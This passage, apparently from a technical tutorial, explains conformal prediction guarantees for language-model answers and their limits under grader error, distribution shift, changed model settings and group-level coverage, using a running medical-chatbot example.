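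### Which guarantee is closest to the answer on the screen

The guarantees differ in what the user sees, what has to be true, and which cases count towards the rate.

| Method | On the screen | What holds at the stated rate | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling a set | Several answers | At least one is acceptable | All questions |
| Filtering claims | A shortened answer, possibly empty | No remaining claim is false | All questions, including those with empty answers |
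| Withholding answers | One answer or none | The answer is right | Only questions with an answer shown |

The guarantee from withholding comes closest to what the patient wants to know, because it applies to the whole answer she is reading and leaves out the questions the service declined to answer. In the earlier yes-or-no example, 90% coverage over all 1,000 questions allowed 100 errors among the 600 single answers. A 10% error limit on the answers shown would allow only 60.

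It is still a rate, and like overall coverage it can hide a much worse rate for one group. Suppose 540 of the 600 answers shown are routine and 36 of those are wrong, while the other 60 are about rare diseases and 24 of those are wrong. The 60 errors make the overall error rate 10%, but the rate for rare-disease answers is 40%. Passing the threshold puts the patient's answer in a group with a known error rate, but doesn't show whether her answer is wrong.

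### A reliability level for the whole system

A developer may prefer a single figure for how far to trust a model on a given task. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, calculates a "reliability level" without access to the model's internal workings. The method samples ten answers to each question, groups those that mean the same thing and ranks the groups by size. The nonconformity score is the rank of the first acceptable answer. The reliability level is the number of calibration questions whose top-ranked answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 94.6% on grade-school mathematics, which corresponds to 474 of 500 questions (474/501 = 0.946).

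Across five models and five benchmarks, the levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%. The lowest was for GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller version of GPT-4.1, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the highest was for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions. These models are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures.

The reliability level is an estimate of how often the most common answer is acceptable. Mouzouni calculates that an estimate from a single calibration set is higher than the true rate 40% to 47% of the time, and so also reports a lower bound with 95% confidence. The bounds are 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the levels. The gap is largest for HumanEval, a set of programming problems with only 82 calibration questions, where the level is 69.9% and the lower bound is 61.4%.

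The method also produces prediction sets, with a warning flag for cases where the right answer may not be among the samples. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains an acceptable answer or, if the model never produced one, the flag. Suppose calibration requires the set to include the top two places in the ranking. If the model answers B seven times and C three times, the set is B and C. If it answers B all ten times, there is no second answer, so the flag takes second place. The system therefore raises the flag whenever all the samples agree, even if their answer is right.

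With a 90% target, this happened so often on three of the five benchmarks that GPT-4.1's sets carried the flag for 72% to 90% of questions. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee is weak for individual items in such cases. A patient would learn little from a flag on her answer if nearly every answer had one.

### When the model never produces a right answer

Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gets the question right. If each draw has a 5% chance of being acceptable, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 draws will be. If each has a 1% chance, that rises to 82%. If no sample is acceptable for a share β of questions, a set made up only of samples can have coverage of at most 1 − β.

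Mouzouni's results for GPT-4.1 come close to this ceiling. The third column shows how often none of 20 samples was acceptable. The last column shows the coverage of the prediction sets with a 90% target, not counting the flag as coverage.

| Benchmark | Reliability level (lower bound) | No acceptable sample | Ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% (95.3%) | 0.5% | 99.5% | 97.6% |
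| Grade-school mathematics | 94.6% (92.9%) | 2.4% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| MMLU exam questions | 83.4% (80.6%) | 15.2% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Film recommendations | 75.4% (68.9%) | 20.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Programming problems | 69.9% (61.4%) | 26.8% | 73.2% | 70.7% |

More calibration data would not raise the last three figures to 90%, because a method can't include right answers that the model never produced. In this situation, the calibration step in the method of Quach and colleagues, which allowed up to 20 samples per question, finds no valid thresholds and the system declines the task. The other methods can still meet their targets, but the claim filter has to delete more claims, since it cannot add true ones that the model left out, and an abstaining system has to withhold more answers.

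Agreement between samples doesn't prove that an answer is right. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, a patient who asks five times may get the same mistake each time, and the repetition makes it look more certain. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4.1's error rate was 21.2% with one sample and still 20.0% when the system took the most common of 20 answers.

### Who decides which calibration answers are right

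Multiple-choice questions come with an answer key, but free-text calibration answers have to be graded. Developers often use another language model for this, in which case the guarantee is about whether that model would grade an answer as correct.

Chen and colleagues compared their marker, which was given the reference text, with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. Its judgments matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%. The students' judgments matched each other on 73.0%, so the model was about as consistent with people as they were with each other. But the marker still disagreed with each student on about a quarter of the claims, and a single disputed claim can decide whether a whole answer counts as true.

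A marker without a reference answer can do much worse. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge answers in a single call without seeing the correct answer, then compared its verdicts with answer keys and software tests. It approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark and on which model had written them. The top figure is imprecise because it rests on only 32 wrong answers, but the judge also approved 93% of the failing solutions to the programming problems. It accepted 91.5% of all solutions to those problems, although only 64.6% worked. The highest reliability level in the study, 96.8% on TruthfulQA, also depends on such a judge, since GPT-4.1 marked its own answers without a reference.

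The judge's overall approval rate would not always reveal the problem. On the film recommendations, only 60% of its verdicts were correct, yet it approved 73.6% of the answers and 75.2% were right. The two rates were close because it approved almost as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones. Taking a majority vote over as many as 20 calls barely changed the approval rate.

Errors like these can push the share of wrong answers shown to users above the intended limit. On the MMLU questions, the judge rejected only 3.8% of GPT-4.1's answers, although 21.2% were wrong. A developer who used those verdicts to calibrate a 10% limit would see no need to withhold any answers, and more than one in five of the answers users saw would be wrong.

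## Checking that the calibration data match the deployed system

Even if every calibration answer is graded correctly, the guarantee holds only while new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. A developer calibrates at a single point in time, with one model and one batch of questions, but people may use the system for months afterward.

Suppose a charity for people with rare diseases recommends the health service to its members. Rare-disease questions rise from 20% to 60% of questions, and routine ones fall from 80% to 40%. The model and threshold don't change, and the success rates stay at 95% for routine questions and 70% for rare-disease ones. The service still prints "90% guaranteed" under each reply, but in 1,000 questions it now has 380 + 420 = 800 successes, so coverage has dropped from 90% to 80%.

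This change makes no difference to the patient, because the rate for questions like hers stayed at 70%. Other changes can lower that rate.

### What can change after calibration

Exchangeability fails if the deployed system receives a larger share of hard questions than the calibration set contained, because the next question's nonconformity score is then more likely to rank near the top. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* when the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question does not. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *SConU*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. They calibrated on psychology questions and allowed a 28% miss rate. The miss rate was usually higher on the other 13 subjects and reached 83% in mathematics.

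A new mix of questions does no harm if the model is equally good at the new questions, since their scores then look like the old ones. A developer can detect a change in the mix without knowing any right answers, and counting topics may be enough. In the example, about 60 of the next 100 questions would concern rare diseases, instead of the expected 20 or so.

The model can also change when providers update it or engineers adjust settings to save memory or time. The same question then gets different scores from the ones used to set the threshold. Developers can detect most of these changes by logging the model version and settings. If another company runs the model, the developer can send the model the same test questions every day and compare the outputs. Recalibrating takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the old answer key still applies, but for free text someone has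 to mark the new answers.

A language model's output also depends on the text around the question, such as the developer's instructions and any documents the system retrieves. A calibration question that came with a current drug leaflet is not exchangeable with one that comes with an outdated leaflet. Chen and colleagues deliberately created a similar mismatch by planting false claims. Comparing the retrieved documents with those used in calibration would reveal a new or missing source, but not always a change in the facts. If a regulator withdraws drug A, some calibration answers that were right become wrong, and only marking the answers again would show this.

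Each turn in a conversation depends on the ones before it. If the service mistakes the patient's disease in its first reply, the next four replies may repeat the error. The order of the turns matters, so they are not exchangeable. Misses also cluster. A 10% miss rate could mean one bad reply in every ten-turn conversation, or one conversation in ten that is wrong throughout. Comparing miss rates by turn number and counting how often one miss follows another would distinguish these cases. A developer can get closer to exchangeability by calibrating on whole conversations with different users and giving each conversation a single score.

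Users who adapt are a harder problem, because the system's own replies cause the mismatch. If early users find the service good on rare diseases, others may send it harder questions. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes this *feedback covariate shift*, in which the new distribution of questions depends on the data the developer happened to draw, from standard covariate shift, in which it does not. A different calibration set would have led to a different threshold, different replies and therefore different later questions. Comparing the questions of new and returning users would give some evidence of such adaptation.

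People may also rephrase a question until they get a reply they like. Xie points out that repeated prompting and selective use of outputs raise a problem of "optional stopping". A reply chosen because it looked good is not a typical reply, so the usual rate may not apply to it. Logs of near-identical questions from the same user would show how common this is.

### How much the settings matter

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of changing a model's quantization and temperature while keeping the trained model and the source of the questions the same. *Quantization* means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and they tested 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. *Temperature* is a number that divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Lower temperatures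 exaggerate the differences between options, and higher ones reduce them. They tested each version at temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 12 combinations.

Changing the temperature can change coverage. Suppose four one-letter options have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these numbers and rescales them, giving 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 in the same order. A threshold of 0.85, which keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15, keeps three options at temperature 1 but only two at temperature 0.5. If the third option is right, the change of temperature has caused a miss.

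The study covered eight small language models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks with fixed lists of answers:

- MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question
- CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions
- DBpedia-14, which involves sorting texts into 14 categories
- MobileActions, which tests the choice of actions on a phone.

The main experiment used the same nonconformity score as the earlier multiple-choice example. Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated with each of the 12 combinations in turn, then ran the models in 4-bit form at temperature 0.5. The table gives the average coverage across the eight models for a 90% target, with the average number of answers per set in brackets. The "worst" column uses, for each model, the mismatched calibration that gave the lowest coverage. For the last column, they computed a threshold for each of the 12 combinations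 and used the highest.

| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% (7.1) | 63.9% (4.0) | 50.8% (2.6) | 91.9% (7.5) |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% (2.0) | 82.7% (1.4) | 78.9% (1.2) | 91.5% (2.1) |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% (1.6) | 86.3% (1.3) | 82.7% (1.1) | 92.2% (2.0) |
| MobileActions | 90.1% (1.0) | 89.7% (1.0) | 88.2% (1.0) | 91.3% (1.1) |

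On MMLU-Pro, a developer who tested only with matched settings would have reported coverage of 0.902. With mismatched settings, coverage averaged 0.639 and fell to 0.508 in the worst case. Random variation in the calibration draw cannot explain this gap, because the calibration sets had at least 2,500 questions and such variation would shift coverage by only about 0.6 percentage points.

Although the mismatched sets were less reliable, they would look better to a user because smaller sets make the system seem more decisive. On MMLU-Pro, the mismatched sets contained 4.0 options on average, compared with 7.1 for the matched sets.

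The effect varied a lot between models. On DBpedia-14, average mismatched coverage ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6%, above the target, for another. A low temperature in the deployed system seemed to be the main danger. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three levels of quantization, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 64.8%, compared with 84.2% when they kept 4-bit quantization and averaged over the four temperatures. Even then, the worst calibration for one model on DBpedia-14 gave coverage of 22%.

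A developer who knows the deployed settings can calibrate with them and avoid the problem. If the settings vary, a threshold calibrated on pooled data from all 12 combinations is set to give 90% coverage only on average over them. On MMLU-Pro, it gave 68.6% for the combination in use. Using the highest of the 12 combinations' separate thresholds guarantees 90% for each combination but gives larger sets. A third method estimates the current settings from the model's output and reserves half the allowed errors for wrong estimates. On MMLU-Pro, its coverage was 97%, but its sets contained 8.6 options on average. For two models, they contained about 9.5, so they excluded almost none of the options.

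Doula and Mühlhäuser caution that a mismatch does not always lower coverage, and that they have no theory to predict when it will. They tested a limited grid of settings and no free-text answers. Their models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, in which the drop in coverage may be a different size. A developer with access to the raw outputs can avoid part of the temperature problem by computing nonconformity scores at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to generate answers.

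### Testing live questions

Exchangeability has consequences that a developer can test. Suppose the system measures how uncertain the model is about each question, for example by how widely its probability is spread over different answers. For a new question, the developer computes

p = (1 + number of calibration questions at least as uncertain) / (n + 1).

If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions and there are no ties, p is equally likely to take any of its n + 1 possible values. Over many live questions, the values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small values would mean that live questions are harder for the model than the calibration questions.

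Wang and colleagues apply this test to individual questions and decline to answer when p is too small. If only one of 99 calibration questions is as uncertain as the new question, p is 2/100, and a system with a 5% cut-off would decline. In the psychology experiment, a filter of this kind cut the miss rate for mathematics from 83% to 15% and kept the other subjects within the 28% limit. With some other calibration subjects, there were still too many misses. The researchers then made the test stricter by counting only calibration questions whose own prediction sets contained the right answer.

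The filter has drawbacks for someone with an unusual question. With a 5% cut-off, it rejects up to 5% of questions even when nothing has changed, specifically those the model is least certain about. The patient's question could easily be among them. Because the filter is based only on uncertainty, it also accepts unfamiliar questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

Other tests follow the whole stream of questions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, mention work by Vovk and others on sequential tests, which update after every new case. Such a test can work like a bet. Suppose the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and has each reply marked. A miss doubles the stake, and a success multiplies it by 8/9. If each reply has a 10% chance of being a miss, the average multiplier is

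0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the miss rate has risen to 20%, as in the health service after the charity's recommendation, the stake grows by about 4.5% per reply and typically reaches 20 after about 70 marked replies. The developer can treat that as an alarm. It is strong evidence that the miss rate is above 10%, but it doesn't show why. The questions may have changed, or the original calibration may have been unlucky.

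Setting the alarm at a higher stake produces fewer false alarms but delays real ones. Xie suggests also monitoring other quantities, including users' corrections and error rates for particular groups. After an alarm, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and calibrate again. Users continue to see the old guarantee until it is suspended. In the example, the first 70 replies after the change would contain about 14 misses instead of 7. If experts marked only one reply in 100, about 7,000 replies would go out before the alarm, including about 1,400 misses.

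### Reweighting the calibration questions

When only the mix of questions has changed, the old calibration set may still be usable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration question by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of such questions now divided by their share at calibration. In the example, routine questions get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and rare-disease questions get 0.6/0.2 = 3.

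The developer sorts the nonconformity scores as usual but adds up weights instead of counting questions. The threshold is the score at which the running total reaches 90% of the total weight. That total includes the weight of the new question, which goes above every calibration score because its own score isn't known yet. This weight replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula.

If the weights are right, coverage under the new mix is at least 90%. The higher threshold might give 97.5% coverage for routine questions and 85% for rare-disease ones, which averages to 90% (0.4 × 97.5% + 0.6 × 85%). The patient would benefit because coverage for questions like hers would rise from 70% to 85%, but it would still be below the rate on the label, and sets would be larger for everyone.

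Reweighting also makes the threshold depend more heavily on fewer questions. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of calibration questions is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With 800 routine questions weighted 0.5 and 200 rare-disease questions weighted 3, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9) = 500. Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 500 equally weighted questions.

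A bigger change can make the method useless. Suppose only one of the 1,000 calibration questions concerned a rare disease, and such questions now make up 60% of those the deployed system receives. That calibration question gets a weight of 600, the other 999 share a weight of 400, and a new rare-disease question adds another 600. The new question sits at the top of the list with more than a third of the total weight. The weights below it therefore cannot add up to 90%, and the system has to return every possible answer. If the calibration set came from a population with no rare-disease questions, the likelihood ratio doesn't exist.

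Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weighting method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils (wing sections), using 5,000 random splits of the data. With a 90% target, ordinary split conformal prediction had average coverage of 90.2% on test data like the calibration data. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting brought it back to 90.8%. With weighting, coverage varied more from split to split, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective number of cases.

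In that test the researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A developer usually has to estimate them, and one way is to train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a question a 75% chance of being new, that question's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This method requires many live questions, but not their correct answers. On the airfoil data, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage.

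Sometimes the shares of a few groups are enough to compute the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine a hospital that will not release which patients have a sensitive trait but will report what fraction do. Another hospital needs only that fraction from the first to compute the weights, as long as patients with the trait are otherwise alike at both hospitals, and so are patients without it. The routine and rare-disease weights above depend on the same assumption. If the charity's members ask harder questions about rare diseases than earlier users did, a weight of 3 will not correct for the difference.

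The airfoil data had only five features per case, but a question to a chatbot can be any text. Barber and colleagues note that the likelihood ratio must be known or closely approximated, which is difficult when the inputs have many features. The method also assumes that each answer to a given question is as likely to be right as before. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for the opposite case, *label shift*, in which how often each answer is right changes, but the mix of questions that go with that answer does not. During a flu outbreak, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

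### Limiting the damage from an unknown change

Often the developer doesn't know what has changed. Barber and colleagues proved a limit on how far coverage can then drop. They measure change by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

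Let Z be the list of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same list with the new case and calibration case i swapped. If the data are exchangeable, Z and Zⁱ have the same distribution. The developer gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The shortfall below the target coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where d is the total variation distance. For independent cases, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

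If every dᵢ is 0.01, coverage can fall by at most about 2 percentage points, so small changes have little effect on coverage. For large changes, the bound can be much larger than the actual loss. In the health service, the share of rare-disease questions rose from 20% to 60%, so dᵢ is 0.4 if nothing else changed. The bound allows a loss of 64 points, which would leave coverage of 26%, but the actual loss is 10 points. A tighter version of the bound compares only the distributions of the nonconformity scores, so it excludes changes that don't affect the scores, such as a new style of greeting that doesn't change the model's answers.

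Giving recent cases more weight can make the bound smaller when they resemble the new case more than old cases do. Suppose the developer has 1,000 marked questions in order of arrival, and the mix changed just before the last 200. With equal weights, the 800 old questions lead to a bound of about 51 points on the loss. If the latest question instead has a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on, the old questions have only 13% of the total weight, and the bound falls to 8.5 points. However, the effective number of calibration questions also falls, from 1,000 to about 200, and the developer needs a steady supply of newly marked answers.

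Barber and colleagues illustrate this with records of electricity use in Australia. Ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the version with fixed weights stayed close to it. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage. Likelihood-ratio weights offer no such protection if the developer gets them wrong. Nobody can normally calculate the bound for a live system, because the distances are unknown. A developer who chooses the weights is assuming that the questions with large weights are similar to the next one.

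### Adjusting the error level after each answer

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about how the data change. Their method instead requires someone to reveal the right answer after each prediction. The system computes its threshold with an adjustable error level αₜ in place of α, and updates it after each question:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

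Here errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the error level, which makes the next sets larger, while a success raises it a little and makes them smaller.

Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With a 90% target, a success then raises αₜ by 0.0005 and a miss lowers it by 0.0045, so nine successes cancel one miss. If 100 questions produced 20 misses after the health service's mix changed, αₜ would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and the service would be using the threshold for a 95% target. In practice αₜ would fall more slowly, because the sets would grow as it fell and there would be fewer misses.

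After T questions, the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

The proof relies on αₜ always staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the system returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the system returns nothing, so it misses and αₜ falls. Because too many misses lower αₜ and too few raise it, the limits on αₜ also limit how far the total number of misses can be above or below the allowed number. This works for any sequence of questions, even one an opponent has chosen.

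With γ = 0.005 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 181/T. After 1,000 questions it is 18.1 percentage points, so the miss rate could be as high as 28.1%. To guarantee a miss rate within one point of the target, the service needs 18,100 questions with revealed answers. If experts check one random reply in 100, collecting that many takes about 1.8 million questions.

Gibbs and Candès applied the adaptive method to daily swings in share prices, where the right answer is known the next day. They examined 12 stocks and showed four for which the ordinary method clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, the ordinary method lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows for all the stocks.

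A chatbot seldom gets such feedback. The patient may never find out whether the drug was the best choice, and users who report errors are not a random sample. Choosing the step size also involves a tradeoff. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a small step makes the sets adapt slowly, and lists several later methods that address this. A large step makes the sets adapt quickly, but they may then swing between very large and very small.

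### Reaching 90% with useless sets

The long-run guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because a system can meet it without using the questions. It could return all possible answers nine times in a row, return nothing the tenth time, and repeat the cycle. Nine sets in ten would contain the right answer, so long-run coverage would be exactly 90%.

Adaptive conformal inference can produce this pattern itself. Suppose the model gives every option the same score on every question. With γ = 0.005, the service returns every option for about the first 1,800 questions, while αₜ climbs from 0.1 to 1. The service then returns an empty set, which counts as a miss and lowers αₜ by 0.0045. Nine full sets bring αₜ back to its previous value, and another empty set follows. The long-run miss rate still meets the guarantee, but none of the sets is useful.

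Ordinary marginal coverage can also be achieved trivially, such as by choosing at random between a full set and an empty one. But it still gives the next question a 90% chance of success, averaged over the draw of the data. Long-run coverage doesn't guarantee this. In the repeating cycle, every tenth question gets an empty set, and the rest get a list that rules nothing out. If the patient's question comes tenth, she has no chance of seeing the right painkiller, even though the service's record is exactly 90%.

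Gibbs and Candès also show that if the data change slowly and the prediction algorithm has a certain simple form, their method achieves approximately the target coverage at most individual steps, which rules out the worst of these patterns.

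## Narrowing the guarantee to questions like this one

The patient's question names her rare disease, so the service can tell which group she belongs to. The success rate for that group is 70%, not the stated 90%. The obvious fix is to calibrate that group separately.

### A separate threshold for each group

The developer sorts the calibration questions into groups, computes each group's threshold from that group's scores alone, and applies it to new questions in the group. A new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions in its group, so the usual rank argument applies. Vovk proves that the miss rate in every group is at most α, averaged over calibration sets.

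Suppose 400 of 2,000 calibration questions concern rare diseases. The threshold for rare-disease questions is then the 361st smallest of their 400 scores. This is higher than the old shared threshold, so coverage for these questions rises from 70% to 90%. The model is no better at rare diseases than before, so higher coverage requires larger sets, and the patient gets a longer list of drugs. The threshold for routine questions falls, which makes their sets smaller and lowers their coverage from 95% to about 90%. A developer who doesn't want this can choose a different α for each group. Vovk gives the example of a spam filter, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through.

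The groups can also depend on the candidate answer. For each possible diagnosis, the system compares the candidate's score only with the scores of calibration cases that had that diagnosis. Coverage is then at least 90% for patients with each disease. This helps the undiagnosed patient, because the guarantee holds whichever disease she has.

Guaranteeing coverage for each group requires more calibration data. A group that makes up 1% of 2,000 calibration questions has 20 examples. The group's coverage is still above 90% when averaged across calibrations, but about 18% of calibrations would leave the group's coverage below 85%. Each group also needs at least 9 examples for a 90% target, or 99 for a 99% target. Getting 99 examples for this group would take about 9,900 calibration questions in all.

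Groups shrink quickly when the developer combines features. Ten disease categories, four age bands, two sexes and five levels of kidney function make 400 groups, with an average of five calibration questions in each. The same problem arises in free-text systems. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use separate thresholds to filter claims out of language-model answers in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. They note that small groups keep their guarantee through stricter filtering, which removes more claims from their answers.

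### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every exact question

If the developer keeps splitting the groups, each one eventually contains a single exact question. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, divide the inputs into cells of similar cases and guarantee coverage within each cell. The guarantee they describe ranges from marginal coverage, when one cell holds all the inputs, toward coverage for each exact input as the cells shrink.

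Lei and Wasserman and Vovk proved that no useful method can reach the far end of this scale without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution of the data and almost every input x. If the answers are numbers, its prediction intervals then have infinite expected length at almost every x that is not an *atom*. An atom is an exact input with a positive probability of occurring. A blood pressure rounded to a whole number is an atom, while a measurement with unlimited decimal places is not.

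Vovk's version for a fixed list of answers is just as discouraging. At almost every non-atomic input, every possible answer, however absurd, must appear in the set with probability at least 1 − α. With four options and a 90% target, the sets contain at least 3.6 options on average, and a program that ignored the question could reach the same coverage with sets of that average size.

The proof relies on the fact that an unseen input could have any right answer. Two worlds could be identical except in a tiny region around one input x, where the right answer in the second world is always B. If one question in a million falls in that region, at least 99.8% of calibration sets with 2,000 questions contain nothing from it, and those sets look the same in both worlds. The guarantee has to hold in the second world, so the prediction set at x must include B at least 90% of the time there. Because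 the calibration data differ between the worlds at most 0.2% of the time, the prediction set must include B at least 89.8% of the time in the first world too. The same argument applies to every other answer, and shrinking the region brings the figure up to 90%. With numerical answers, the right answer in the second world can be spread over an arbitrarily wide range, so no finite expected length is enough.

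A written question is technically an atom, because any text that people might type has nonzero probability, but this makes little difference. The argument only requires the exact wording to be unlikely to appear in the calibration set. For a probability of one in a million, the figure is again 89.8%.

The theorem limits what a developer can promise without assumptions. A particular system may still have coverage close to 90% on every kind of question, but the developer cannot prove it with a calibration set.

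### Guarantees for every large group

A developer might instead ask for a weaker guarantee of good coverage in every group above a certain size. In the work containing the blood-pressure example, Barber and colleagues consider coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means at least 95% coverage in any group that includes at least a tenth of patients.

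A crude way to achieve this is to aim for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% instead of 95%. The method then misses five out of 1,000 patients. Even if all five belong to the same group of 100, coverage in that group is 95%.

Raising coverage to protect small groups makes the sets much larger. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a 99.5% interval is 43% longer than a 95% interval. Protecting groups as small as 1% requires 99.95% coverage, which makes intervals 78% longer than at 95% and requires at least 1,999 calibration cases. For multiple-choice questions, a threshold that strict may rule out almost no options.

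Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. Let L(p) be the shortest average interval that someone who knew the distribution could use to get marginal coverage p. If the inputs have no atoms, any method with the group guarantee has an expected length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the length for the crude method. Smaller values of c describe a variant that uses an even higher coverage target but randomly returns an empty set for some patients.

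The bound is so high because "every group" includes groups that nobody would define in advance. Suppose each question has one right answer and the system misses 1% of all questions. Someone could group those questions with another 9% that the system gets right. This group makes up a tenth of all questions and has coverage of only 90%, which breaks the 95% guarantee. Ruling out such groups requires keeping misses below 0.5% of all questions.

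Barber and colleagues point out that a patient cares about patients similar to herself, not arbitrary collections of dissimilar ones. Useful guarantees become possible again if the developer restricts the groups. How useful they can be depends on the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of groups is by the largest number of cases the class can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a given point, and each patient has d measurements, the VC dimension is d + 1.

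With n cases, a VC dimension of 2n + 2 or more can leave the developer no better off than with the crude method, at least if the guarantee must hold for all exchangeable data. For 2,000 cases and groups of this kind, the VC dimension reaches that level at 4,001 measurements per patient. Software that compares texts by meaning often turns each text into a list of thousands of numbers, so "all questions similar to this one" can already be too flexible. Barber and colleagues show that intervals can be close to the best of their type when the VC dimension is well below δn/(log n)². With δ = 0.1 and ignoring a constant factor, that limit is about 3 for 2,000 cases and 75 for 100,000.

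### What repeated questions or smoothness would change

The theorem does not apply to inputs that repeat. If the same input keeps occurring, the developer can calibrate on its earlier occurrences alone, as Vovk notes. This makes sense when the right answer varies between occurrences. If a question has only one right answer and the calibration set already contains it, the service could look the answer up.

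Another helpful assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar distributions of answers. Nearby cases then provide evidence about a new one, and the strange region in the proof cannot exist. Lei and Wasserman's method guarantees coverage within each cell for any distribution. Under smoothness and other regularity conditions, its coverage at each input also approaches the target as the data grow and the cells shrink. Vovk mentions that under the stronger assumption that the answer depends linearly on the input with normally distributed errors, a method can guarantee coverage at each exact input with sets of reasonable size.

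Smoothness is plausible for blood pressure as a function of age, but less plausible for text, where changing a few letters can reverse the meaning. The calibration data also cannot reveal a sudden change between the inputs they contain.

### Choosing groups and weightings in advance

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from a different way of writing coverage for every exact input. It holds at exactly 1 − α if and only if

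E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 when the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a 90% target, the bracket is +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a miss. The function f determines how much each question counts. If f is 1 for every question, the equation describes marginal coverage. If f is 1 for rare-disease questions and 0 for the rest, it describes coverage in that group. The health service passes the marginal test but fails the group test, because the 140 successes and 60 misses on its rare-disease questions give 140 × 0.1 − 60 × 0.9 = −40.

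Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for every f, Gibbs and colleagues let the developer choose the class of functions for which it must hold. For a list of groups, the threshold becomes a sum of adjustments. It might start at 0.80 for everyone, with 0.10 added for a rare disease and 0.03 for being over 65, so a patient over 65 with a rare disease gets a threshold of 0.93.

The method finds the adjustments by *quantile regression*, which minimizes a total penalty. With a 90% target, each calibration score above its threshold adds 0.9 times its distance from the threshold, and each score below adds 0.1 times its distance. Raising a threshold slightly reduces the penalty by 0.9 per unit for every score above it and increases it by 0.1 per unit for every score below it. The two effects balance when one score in ten is above. Because each group has its own adjustment, the balance holds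 within each group. To include the new question in the fit, the method adds each candidate answer's score to the data in turn, refits the thresholds, and keeps the answer if its score is within the new threshold. This step replaces the "+ 1" in the ordinary rank formula.

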